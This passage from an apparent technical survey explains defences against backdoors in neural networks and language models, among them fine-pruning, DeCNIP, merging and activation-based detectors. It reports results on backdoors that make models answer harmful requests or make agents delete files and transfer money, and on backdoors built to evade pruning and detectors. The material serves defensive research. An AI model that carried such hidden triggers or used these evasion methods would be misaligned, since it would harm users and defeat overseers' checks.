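The defender could weaken B instead of removing it. If the classifier multiplies B by a factor d, the clean speed-limit sign scores 1 − 3d, and the stop sign with the sticker scores 3 − 5d when the backdoor is in B. Both answers are correct when d is between 1/3 and 3/5. A defender with clean pictures can find the lower limit, because the classifier misreads the speed-limit sign below it. To find the upper limit, the defender needs a picture with the sticker.

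Liu and colleagues made versions of their three networks in which the backdoor and the normal task used the same units, and pruning alone failed on these versions. In the face network, accuracy on clean inputs was below 23% by the time the attack success rate fell. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% in the original version.

Fine-tuning on clean data has the opposite weakness. It changes units that also serve the normal task, but not those that are idle on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned first and then fine-tuned, which they called fine-pruning. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

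| Network | Units used by the backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly idle ones | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Mostly idle ones | 77 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | Mostly idle ones | 99 | 92 | 29 |
| Faces | Shared ones | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Shared ones | 78 | 52 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Shared ones | 90 | 42 | 37 |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. Attack success rates stayed higher for traffic signs, partly because any misreading of a sign with a note on it counted as a successful attack. The face network doesn't quite fit the explanation, since fine-tuning alone removed its backdoor even when the backdoor used idle units.

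### Fine-pruning against more backdoors

Later tests were less favourable. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried fine-pruning on eight kinds of backdoor in image classifiers. It reduced the attack success rate by more than 80 percentage points for five of them, but the other three still worked on 59% to 73% of pictures with the trigger. Attackers had designed two of those three to survive further training. The team also reports a significant loss of clean accuracy, which Liu and colleagues did not.

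In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tested 12 kinds of backdoor in a classifier of everyday objects. After fine-pruning, seven of the 12 still had success rates above 60%. One of these, a BadNets patch, worked 72% of the time, whereas in *TrojanZoo* fine-pruning had cut a similar backdoor's success rate to about 10%. How well fine-pruning works therefore depends on details of the model and trigger that a defender may not know.

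Xu and Koffas also tested three newer pruning methods. ANP disturbs the weights to find units that could activate a backdoor. RNP makes the model unlearn its normal task and then recover it, which exposes units that the task doesn't need. CLP uses no data and removes the units whose output could change most sharply when the input changes slightly. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for six backdoors.

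| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 100 | 72 | 1 | 49 | 14 |
| Blend (image mixed into the picture) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 58 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Narcissus | 100 | 97 | 49 | 98 | 95 |
| Adap-Blend | 100 | 96 | 68 | 100 | 2 |
| Grond | 98 | 100 | 94 | 88 | 85 |

Grond is an additional backdoor that the researchers built. For 11 of the 12 existing backdoors, at least one of the four methods reduced the success rate to about 6% or less. The exception was Narcissus, which ANP reduced to 49%. This is encouraging, but no single method worked on all of them, and a defender without the trigger can't tell which method has worked.

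### Subtle triggers that stand out in the weights

A backdoor can be easy to remove by pruning even if its trigger is hard to see. WaNet's trigger bends the picture too slightly for people to notice, but all four pruning methods nearly eliminated the backdoor. Its success rate after pruning averaged 2.6%, compared with 34% for the BadNets patch and 40% for Blend, both of which are easy to see.

Xu and Koffas suggest that a tiny change in the picture can alter the answer only if some units respond to it very strongly. They measured this response for each unit k as:

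TAC(k) = the average of ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(x′)‖ over clean inputs x,

where fₖ is the unit's output and x′ is the same input with the trigger added. In most backdoored models, a few units had much higher values than the rest. For each of ten backdoors the researchers examined this way, removing those units eliminated the backdoor and preserved most of the clean accuracy. Calculating TAC requires the trigger, so the measure can explain why pruning works but can't serve as a practical defence.

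The researchers designed Grond to avoid this concentration, and it behaves more like the backdoor in unit B of the tiny classifier. Removing the units with the highest TAC values also reduced clean accuracy. In all three versions they tested, Grond kept a success rate of at least 84% after each of the four pruning methods. None of the five detectors flagged more than five of the 20 Grond models in any group. Pruning can therefore work well against existing backdoors but fail against one designed with its effect on the weights in mind.

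### Handcrafted backdoors and the case against a complete defence

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing a finished model's weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether defences that act on the weights could remove such backdoors. They added random noise to the weights until clean accuracy fell by 5%, and the backdoors still worked at least 98% of the time. When they instead limited the size of the largest weights, with the same loss of accuracy, the backdoors worked at least 86% of the time. Looking for unusual weights didn't help, because the overall distribution of weights in a backdoored model closely resembled a clean model's.

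Handcrafted backdoors still had success rates of 81% to 96% after fine-pruning with a 5% accuracy loss. Backdoors planted by poisoning had similar rates in the same test, at 69% to 98%. The handcrafted ones were harder to remove from classifiers of house numbers but easier to remove from classifiers of everyday objects. These figures are stronger evidence against fine-pruning in general than evidence that handcrafted backdoors are especially resistant to it.

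Hong and colleagues also argue that no defence can stop every possible backdoor. They compare a neural network to a compiled program from an outside contractor. Security tools can recognise known malicious code, but no automatic tool can find every new backdoor. An attacker can set millions or billions of weights to any values, and neural networks can in principle compute any function. Verifying a property of a network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Some recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in, can compute anything a computer can, so no procedure can answer every question about their properties.

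This argument concerns the worst case, and Hong and colleagues present its conclusion as a belief, not a theorem. The conclusion agrees with the proofs by Christiano and colleagues and by Pichler and colleagues that no defence works against every backdoor. Hong and colleagues also believe that for any single backdoored network, some defence could detect the backdoor, so their argument doesn't rule out a defence that works against most of the backdoors people actually plant. They accept that fine-tuning would remove any backdoor in the weights if it went on long enough, because it would amount to training the model from scratch, but this is little help to a defender who hired someone else to avoid the cost of training.

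### Critical neuron isolation pruning in language models

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, released in July 2026, describes DeCNIP, a pruning method for language models. It targets units that respond to a trigger rather than units that are idle when no trigger is present. Every backdoor tested made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

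Since the defender doesn't have the trigger, DeCNIP first searches for substitutes. It uses gradients to find three-token strings that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and bore little or no relation to the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. In Llama 2, their average success rate was 80%, compared with 82% for the planted triggers.

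The next step compares activations in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. Let T be a unit's average activation when a harmful request contains one of the strings, and let N be its average without them, with harmless and harmful requests counting equally. If both are positive, DeCNIP selects the unit when:

T − N > η and (T − N) / N > λ.

For Llama 2, the thresholds were η = 1 and λ = 0.25. A unit whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 meets both conditions, but a rise from 10 to 11.5 doesn't because it is only a 15% increase. In some parts of the layer, DeCNIP also selects units whose activation changes sign, if the difference is greater than η.

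Finally, DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the selected units by 0.1, which weakens the units without removing them. It selects only about 0.1% of the units.

The team tested five models with four backdoors each, two planted by fine-tuning and two by editing the weights. The table gives percentages averaged over the four backdoors. The attack success rates come from 712 harmful requests with the planted triggers, and the programming scores come from the HumanEval test.

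| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Programming before | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 82.4 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 81.1 | 0.2 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 30.0 | 0.3 | 45.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 67.9 | 1.5 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 64.6 | 0.2 | 80.8 | 79.2 |

Across the five models, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 2.5%. In a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it fell from 57% to 7%. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, dropped by less than one point in every case. One Gemma model scored only 1% on programming even before the defence, while the other three scored about 60%, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem.

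Other methods did much worse. A pruning method designed to make language models smaller left the average attack success rate at 30% and reduced Llama 3.1's programming score from 49% to 2%. Quantising the models to 4 bits left the rate at 52%.

### How much to weaken the selected units

A model needs the units that DeCNIP selects. The next table shows what happened to a Qwen3 model with one of the backdoors when the team multiplied the selected weights by different factors. A factor of 0 removes the units, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged.

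| Factor | Attack success rate | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.25 | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 78.5% | 81.0% |

Removing about one unit in 1,000 destroyed the model's programming ability, so the backdoor and normal behaviour share these units. As in the tiny classifier, only a limited range of factors works. A factor of 0.01, which the paper's list of settings gives by mistake, would have ruined the model. At 0.25, the model would have passed the programming test, but the backdoor would still have worked more than 40% of the time. A wider range of factors worked for Llama 3.1, which had an attack success rate of only 1.8% at 0.25.

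A defender without the trigger could use the smallest factor that preserves the model's abilities. For this Qwen3 model, that factor would have been between 0.01 and 0.1, low enough to suppress the backdoor. This may not work for every backdoor. In Liu and colleagues' face network with shared units, no amount of pruning removed the backdoor while preserving accuracy.

DeCNIP requires the model's weights, 50 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, but not the original training data or a clean copy of the model. The paper assumes that the defender doesn't know the trigger, but its experiments kept a substitute string only if it reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate. A real defender can't calculate that threshold without knowing the trigger and would have to choose a fixed one.

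The method only searches for strings that stop a model from refusing, so it would need adapting for other target behaviours, as Microsoft's scanner would.

### Judging removal without the trigger

A defender without the trigger can usually measure only clean accuracy, which is weak evidence of whether pruning has worked. After fine-pruning, Xu and Koffas's Blend and WaNet classifiers had almost the same clean accuracy, 93.1% and 93.0%, but the Blend backdoor still worked 100% of the time and the WaNet backdoor less than 5% of the time.

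A defender can use substitute triggers to estimate how often a backdoor still works after the defence. With DeCNIP's own strings, the average attack success rate after the defence was about 3%, close to the 2.5% for the planted triggers. The two rates differed more in individual results. For one Qwen2.5 backdoor, the strings succeeded 0.25% of the time and the planted trigger 2.4%, though both rates were low.

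This agreement is good evidence that the strings and the planted triggers relied on many of the same units in these models, but it is weaker evidence about a model downloaded from a stranger. Clean models also have accidental triggers that bypass refusals, and the team didn't test DeCNIP on a clean model. If the strings stop working after pruning, the model may have lost a backdoor or only become better at resisting that kind of jailbreak.

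A defender could also plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, prune the copy and measure how far that backdoor's success rate falls. This would show whether the method can remove a backdoor from that model at all, but a large fall would not show that it had also removed a different one. The pruning method CLP, for example, reduced the success rate of the Blend attack to 1% but left that of the Narcissus attack at 98%.

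Even a real drop in the attack success rate can mean that the model no longer works well enough to give a useful answer, harmful or not. When the DeCNIP team completely removed the selected units from a Llama 3.1 model, the rate fell from 87% to 0.1%, but the model then solved only 0.5% of the programming problems.

A low attack success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. With a 2.5% chance of success per independent attempt, an attacker has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Pruning can also activate a dormant backdoor, so the pruned model needs the same tests as any other new model.

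## Several backdoors, adapters and merged weights in one model

In the Qwen3 model that DeCNIP pruned, the backdoor shared units with normal behaviour. A backdoor can also use capacity that the normal task leaves unused. This is clearest in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned training example can plant a backdoor in a linear model without changing its answers to ordinary inputs. This holds when the poisoned example lies in a direction that ordinary data never uses, such as a pixel that is black in every normal picture.

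Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Its backdoored version computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃, where x₃ is zero in all ordinary data. On an ordinary input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, both versions score −1 and answer "no". If an attacker sets x₃ to 1, the backdoored version scores 4 and answers "yes".

Training can produce such a model because it treats the two parts as separate problems. Let f be the list of weights, and split it into a part n for the normal task and a part d along the unused direction. For any ordinary input x, d · x = 0, so:

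f · x = n · x.

Training also penalises large weights. Because n and d are at right angles, the penalty splits too:

‖f‖² = ‖n‖² + ‖d‖².

The poisoned example affects only d, so n is the same as it would be without the poison. To test this, the researchers added an input that was always zero to their data sets. On 100 test inputs, the clean and poisoned models gave the same predictions to two decimal places.

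The guarantee is weaker if ordinary data uses the direction. For n training examples, the model's excess error on clean data (its error beyond that of the best possible predictor) is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times its excess error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. With 1,000 examples, this factor is about 1.001, so a model that learns the mixture well also does well on clean data. In the experiments, clean accuracy sometimes fell modestly.

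Peinemann and colleagues also proved that one training example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a neural network with ReLU units, if the layers are very wide and training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values. They did not prove that such a network's ordinary answers stay exactly the same. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data, but has to know its size and range, the type of model and the training method.

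The paper doesn't study detection. Its guarantees can require a poisoned example far larger than any ordinary one, which an outlier filter might catch, but smaller examples were enough in practice. The linear backdoor is also easy to find in the weights. Training on clean data would leave the weight on x₃ at zero, because a nonzero weight would increase the penalty without reducing the error. A defender who knows that ordinary data never uses x₃ can set its weight to zero and lose nothing.

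Large networks are much harder to read, and they often have spare capacity. Peinemann and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a backdoor requires spare capacity, and a model with enough for one backdoor may have enough for several.

### Training against a known backdoor

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested what happens to an unknown backdoor when a defender trains the model against a different, known one. The experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent in simulated banking, office and daily-life tasks. Each backdoor linked a trigger to one of seven harmful actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money. The triggers came from four families:

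| Trigger family | Example |
|---|---|
| Location | The user is in Reykjavik |
| Network address | The user connects from a particular range of addresses |
| Language | The user writes in French |
| Register | The user writes in a formal, bureaucratic style |

The 14 agents made by full fine-tuning with a single backdoor had an attack success rate of 90% to 100% and a false trigger rate of 0%. Twelve completed between 40% and 75% of their ordinary tasks, while the unmodified model completed 50% to 69%, depending on the setting. The other two completed only 23%, so a backdoor doesn't always leave normal performance intact. But a low score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. A control trained only on harmless examples scored 0% on the daily-life tasks because a formatting fault stopped its tool calls from running.

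The defender first adds a backdoor of their own, with a different trigger and action from the unknown one. They then train the model to do the user's task normally when the known trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

The team tried the first step on 115 pairs of backdoors. In 15 pairs, the defender's backdoor did not take hold. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor in the other 100.

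| Outcome | Pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The original attack worked less than 5% of the time |
| Rerouted | 19 | The model still recognised the trigger but almost never took the original action |
| Partly survived | 10 | The result fell between the other categories |
| Persisted | 15 | The original attack worked at least half the time |

In eight of the 19 rerouted pairs, the original trigger now set off the defender's action at least half the time. Both actions in the experiments came from the same list of harmful actions, but a real defender could avoid this danger by choosing a harmless one. Some pairs counted as erased also showed this takeover, so 56% slightly overstates how often the original trigger lost all effect.

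A backdoor never persisted when the defender's trigger came from the same family as the backdoor's own. This pattern may depend on how the team built the backdoors. To measure recognition, they trained the agent to write a short phrase whenever it noticed a trigger, and triggers in the same family shared a phrase. Training a new action for that phrase could therefore have overwritten the old one. A real attacker would have little reason to include such a phrase, so trying one trigger from every family might not remove a real backdoor.

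The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. In 22 runs, the team trained the agent to ignore the known trigger, and the unknown backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of them. In another 18 runs, they trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14. Most of these runs involved backdoors that the first step had already weakened or erased, so the second step may be less effective against the most persistent ones.

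A high success rate before the defence did not mean that a backdoor would survive it. The team took five backdoors that had persisted and rebuilt them with training examples from a different AI model. The new versions also worked 100% of the time at first, but the defender's training erased four of the five. A defender who practises on their own backdoor therefore can't assume that someone else's will be as easy to remove.

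### Why finding one backdoor is not enough

The researchers then planted two, three or four backdoors in the same agent. Of the 37 backdoors in these agents, 30 had an attack success rate of at least 95% and a false trigger rate below 5%, so most of them worked without much interference from the others.

Backdoors were also harder to remove when an agent had more than one. Adding a defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%), compared with 56% when each agent had only one backdoor to remove. Sometimes one backdoor disappeared while another in the same agent survived. After the defender trained the agent to ignore the added trigger, 19 of 21 original backdoors worked less than 5% of the time.

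In another test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained the agent to ignore it. That backdoor always disappeared. The table shows how many of the other backdoors then worked less than 5% of the time.

| Backdoors in the agent | Others removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 30 of 36 |

Overall, removing one backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others (87%). Removing a network-address backdoor had the least effect on the rest, and in one agent a backdoor that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time.

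Removing one backdoor therefore probably weakens any others, but it doesn't show that they are gone. Retesting with the known trigger would show only that the known backdoor no longer works, so the defender has to repeat the whole search on the repaired model. That search can also favour one trigger over another. Microsoft's scanner, for example, takes its candidates from the largest group of similar leaked texts, so it could miss a second trigger that leaked less often.

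These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one test environment. Removal rates could differ in other models or environments, but even one surviving backdoor shows that a model can still contain others after one is found.

### What a detector can read from an adapter

An adapter can bring a backdoor into a base model that had none. With W for one of the base model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is:

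W′ = W + BA.

B has only a few columns and A has the same small number of rows. For an input x, the layer computes:

W′x = Wx + B(Ax).

Each row of A measures how strongly the input points in one direction, and the matching column of B determines what the adapter adds. If no row responds to an input, the adapter adds nothing. A rule that responds only to a trigger can therefore take up little space. The demonstration adapter in Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) is 35 megabytes.

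A user may attach the adapter to a quantised copy of the base model, or to a copy that already has another adapter. With two adapters, the matrix becomes W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, a combination that the adapters' authors may not have tested.

A separate adapter file gives the defender one advantage, because it contains the whole change and nothing else. A detector can calculate the product BA without running the model. Many different pairs of B and A give the same product, so it makes sense to measure properties of the product itself, such as its singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches an input in each of its main directions.

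Suppose an adapter has singular values of 4, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 18, and the largest value contributes 16 of that, or 89%. If the three values were equal, each would contribute a third. This adapter concentrates its effect in one direction, but only a comparison with clean adapters can show whether that is unusual.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) makes such a comparison for three base models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. Its detector uses the singular values of the changes an adapter makes to four attention matrices. For each base model, the researchers used 400 clean adapters for calibration and 100 poisoned ones, whose triggers included rare tokens and contexts. The detector clearly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones in a held-out test set. It needs neither the trigger nor the training data, so a model-sharing site could use it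 to screen uploads.

Khilar points out that a related detector did much worse on larger models. Its ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. The threshold for one model also did not work for another, so a site would need to recalibrate the detector for every base model. Success on small models is weak evidence that the detector would work on large ones.

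CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes another detector, which checks adapters in two stages before deployment.

A scan of BA cannot detect a backdoor in W. Scanning the adapter is also harder after it has been merged into the base model, because the user then receives only W′. A user who has the exact base model can recover BA by subtracting W from W′. If the publisher has also quantised the merged model, the difference includes rounding errors.

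### Naming a trigger from weight differences

Adapter detectors indicate only whether a model looks poisoned. Khilar's method, published in November 2026, is meant to identify part of the trigger, also without running the suspect model. It subtracts a clean fine-tuned model's weights from the suspect's and finds the token that the difference affects most.

For each token k, the auditor needs x(k), the numbers that normally represent the token when it reaches a given layer. The auditor gets these by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". With ΔW for the difference between the two models' weights, the token's raw score is:

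σ(k) = the average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that receive the layer's input.

A high raw score means little by itself, because all fine-tuning of one base model tends to affect the same tokens. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) is the average and s(k) the standard deviation of the scores from pairs of clean fine-tuned models.

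Suppose "the" scores 10, with a usual average of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, while "ledger" scores 6, with a usual average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The z-score is 1 for "the" and 8 for "ledger". The method calculates z-scores in several early layers, keeps each token's highest z-score and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". It returned an exact piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six in a version of GPT-2. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before building the triggers for this test. The models had learned to answer honestly after similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", so the method could not succeed just by detecting that phrases of this kind were special.

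The auditor needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which can come from unrelated tasks. This is a lighter requirement than the matching control in the *SilentCall* audit or the 500 adapters in the adapter study. Preparation takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse it for every suspect with the same base.

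The highest z-score can also serve as an alarm. It flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models trained at a different learning rate (the size of each training step). After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six. With only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

Khilar's main results come from one artificial task, one target behaviour and models with fewer than half a billion parameters. The test models were fully fine-tuned, so the results may not apply to adapters. In the adapter study, the early layers that Khilar's method reads contained little evidence, and later layers contained much more. The method also outputs only one token, so it could identify at most one of several triggers, and a trigger such as formal language may not correspond to any single token.

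An attacker can defeat the method by training a model against its score. In a test on eight such models, the method recovered none of the triggers, although the backdoors still worked every time and clean accuracy was unchanged. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the ten places the method examined, so a list of the top candidate from each place would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

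Finding the trace doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, the method identified the trigger even though the backdoor no longer worked. An auditor should therefore treat the result as a candidate to test, not a guide to which weights to repair.

### Diluting a backdoor by merging

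Merging a backdoored model with a clean one can weaken the backdoor even if no one has identified it. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this with a clean model that has learned the same task. The defender makes the clean model by training an adapter for the original base model on about 10% of the task's data.

In the simplest version of merging, each new weight is a weighted average. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, n the change that teaches the normal task and d the change that implements the backdoor. If the clean model has a share t of the average, and both models have learned the task in the same way, the result is:

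t(θ₀ + n) + (1 − t)(θ₀ + n + d) = θ₀ + n + (1 − t)d.

In principle, merging the two models in equal parts halves the strength of the backdoor and leaves the normal task at full strength. In practice, merging can also affect normal performance, because the two models learn the task somewhat differently.

Halving the change doesn't always stop the backdoor. If a trigger raises the score for the attacker's answer by 10 in a linear model, it still raises it by 5 after an equal merge. That is enough to produce the attacker's answer whenever the normal answer leads by less than 5.

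*Lethe* also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The definitions did little by themselves. For a backdoor in Llama 2 that needs several trigger words at once, they reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 98%. Merging alone reduced it to 13%, and the two together to 3%.

In tests on sentiment and emotion classification, the full method reduced every attack success rate to below 7%. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after the defence for three backdoors in chat models. DTBA responds to a scenario that can develop over several conversation turns, AutoPoison to a fixed trigger, and VPI to a topic.

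| Model | DTBA | AutoPoison | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 65 → 9.5 | 35 → 3 | 28 → 0 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 38 → 8 | 31.5 → 0 | 43 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 75 → 16 | 5 → 0 | 55 → 4 |

DTBA survived best, and *Lethe* was not always the best defence against it. Fine-pruning reduced DTBA's success rate to 3.5% in Llama 2, but in DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 75% to 85% after fine-pruning.

Chen and colleagues report that *Lethe* usually lowered clean accuracy by less than 3%. The largest exception in their table was DeepSeek-R1 with AutoPoison, where accuracy fell from 93% to 79%. That backdoor had worked only 5% of the time, so the defence did more damage than it prevented. Applying *Lethe* to two clean models that classify emotions changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

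The attack's success rate after merging also depends on the merging method. In one comparison on Llama 2, DTBA's success rate was 2.5% after a merge that combined whole layers from the two models, 10.5% after simple averaging and 36.5% after TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes. It was 17% with *Lethe*'s default method, a curved form of averaging. The main results give 8% for the same model, attack and method, so differences of a few points between methods may not be meaningful.

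Backdoors designed to resist merging survived somewhat better. Across five models, they still worked 9% to 15% of the time after the defence. The researchers tried only one such design, on one task, so this doesn't show how well a more determined attacker could do.

The defence suits a customer who supplied the base model and training data but hired someone else to do the training. A person who downloads a stranger's model may not have suitable data to train a clean version. People who merge models for other reasons can't count on this protection either. If the backdoored model makes up 90% of a weighted average, the change that implements the backdoor keeps 90% of its strength.

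Averaging does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the base model. Both models inherit it as part of θ₀, so the merged model contains it at full strength unless their later training has removed or weakened it.

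## Finding a backdoor from a model's internal activity

If ordinary text never activates a backdoor, a defender who can read the model's activations can look for the backdoor by training a second model to imitate the first on such text. The second model won't learn the backdoor, so the two should differ wherever the backdoor has an effect. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues published a detector based on this idea, which they call activation-matched fine-tuning. Christiano and colleagues' defender uses a similar principle when it compares a model's answer with those of copies learned from random samples.

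### Training a reference model on ordinary prompts

The defender needs a reference model that they believe is clean, such as the public model the suspect model was made from. They run the suspect model on ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer. Haselhorst and colleagues used between 3,000 and 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The defender then fine-tunes the reference model to reproduce those activations.

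Let Sₗ(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x, and let Rₗ(x) be the reference model's. With N prompts, training adjusts the reference model's weights to minimise:

(1/N) × Σ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over all prompts and layers. In practice, the researchers also divide each layer's error by the size of the suspect's activations there. Activations grow from layer to layer, so the last layers would otherwise dominate.

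The matching step removes most of the general differences in activations between the suspect model and its base model. Comparing the two without this step would work less well, because benign fine-tuning also changes activations on almost every prompt. The step needs no labels, examples of the trigger or guess about the target behaviour.

The defender then gives both models a new set of prompts and scores each one:

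s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(Rₗ(x), Sₗ(x))),

where the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If a layer had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (6, 8) would add nothing to the score, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) would add 0.04. The researchers take the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything, so the test never has to produce the harmful behaviour.

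### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

A high score for the trigger alone would be of little use to a defender who doesn't know the trigger. But a backdoored model also has to check whether similar prompts meet the trigger condition. The reference model has not learned this check, so the researchers expect the two models to differ on such prompts even when the backdoor stays inactive.

The paper's Harry Potter model, which quotes Voldemort only when a user sounds obsessed with the series, shows this effect. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsessive tone scored about six standard deviations above the average for all topics. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds stood out less, and the paper gives values between 2.7 and 5.0 standard deviations for them. Neither kind of prompt meets the backdoor's condition, but a person who saw both near the top of a list could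 guess that the next test should combine them.

The method can also reveal the parts of a combined trigger separately. One model's answers favour redistributing wealth only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from supposed civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above average. A black-box tester would have had to combine both conditions in one prompt to see the behaviour.

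### Results for twelve models

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four had backdoors that the team had planted, four had backdoors from other research groups, and four had other kinds of hidden or unusual behaviour, such as political censorship. The team ran every model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one topic or type of request. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, then rated how relevant each group was to each model's hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10.

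The method ranks the groups by their average score. To judge a ranking, the researchers used normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which rewards relevant groups more the higher they appear. If rᵢ is the relevance of the group in place i, the calculation starts with:

DCG = Σ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1).

Dividing the DCG by that of the best possible order gives the nDCG, which is between 0 and 1. With only one relevant group, the nDCG is 1 if that group comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0.11 if it comes last. A random order scores about 0.14 in this case. The table shows the nDCG of eight of the models for the whole ranking and for the top ten groups, where random orders average only 0.01 to 0.02.

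| Condition for the hidden behaviour | Random order | Whole ranking | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| User in acute emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Federal job and policy question | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| The string "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| A memorised string at the end of the prompt | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
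| Sensitive Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The results for all eight backdoored models were clearly better than chance. DeepSeek's result was close to chance, and none of its ten highest groups was relevant. Nobody is known to have planted a backdoor in either Chinese model, and the researchers say their comparison can't show whether any censorship was deliberate.

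The 0.85 for the memorised string overstates the method's success, because the method did not find the string, which has no meaningful neighbours. Instead, it ranked requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and other crimes highest. That could indicate tampering with the model's refusals, but the reference was a separately trained Llama 2 chat model, and two untampered models can also differ in how they handle such requests. The researchers have no formal way to tell these explanations apart.

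They also checked whether some topics would rank highest whichever model was tested. When they compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other models' behaviours, the top-ten scores were almost all zero. The exceptions were mostly between models with related behaviours, such as two that respond to different jailbreak strings. The Harry Potter prompts therefore stood out because of that particular model.

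However, the prompt set was not entirely independent of the backdoors. Claude had no information about them, but the researchers did, and they asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups, but they did not test this.

The experiment shows that the method can direct a reviewer to the right topics, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because none of the 12 suspects was an ordinary model fine-tuned without any unusual behaviour. The researchers treat the top-ranked 5% of groups as suspicious, so about 26 of the 518 groups are flagged for any model, with or without a backdoor.

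### An attacker who knows the method

The researchers also trained six versions of the Harry Potter model to evade their detector. The original model's backdoor never failed or misfired in the test, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. In the evasive versions, the group ranked between 9th and 86th, but the attack success rate fell to between 13% and 48%, and the false trigger rate rose to between 2% and 13%.

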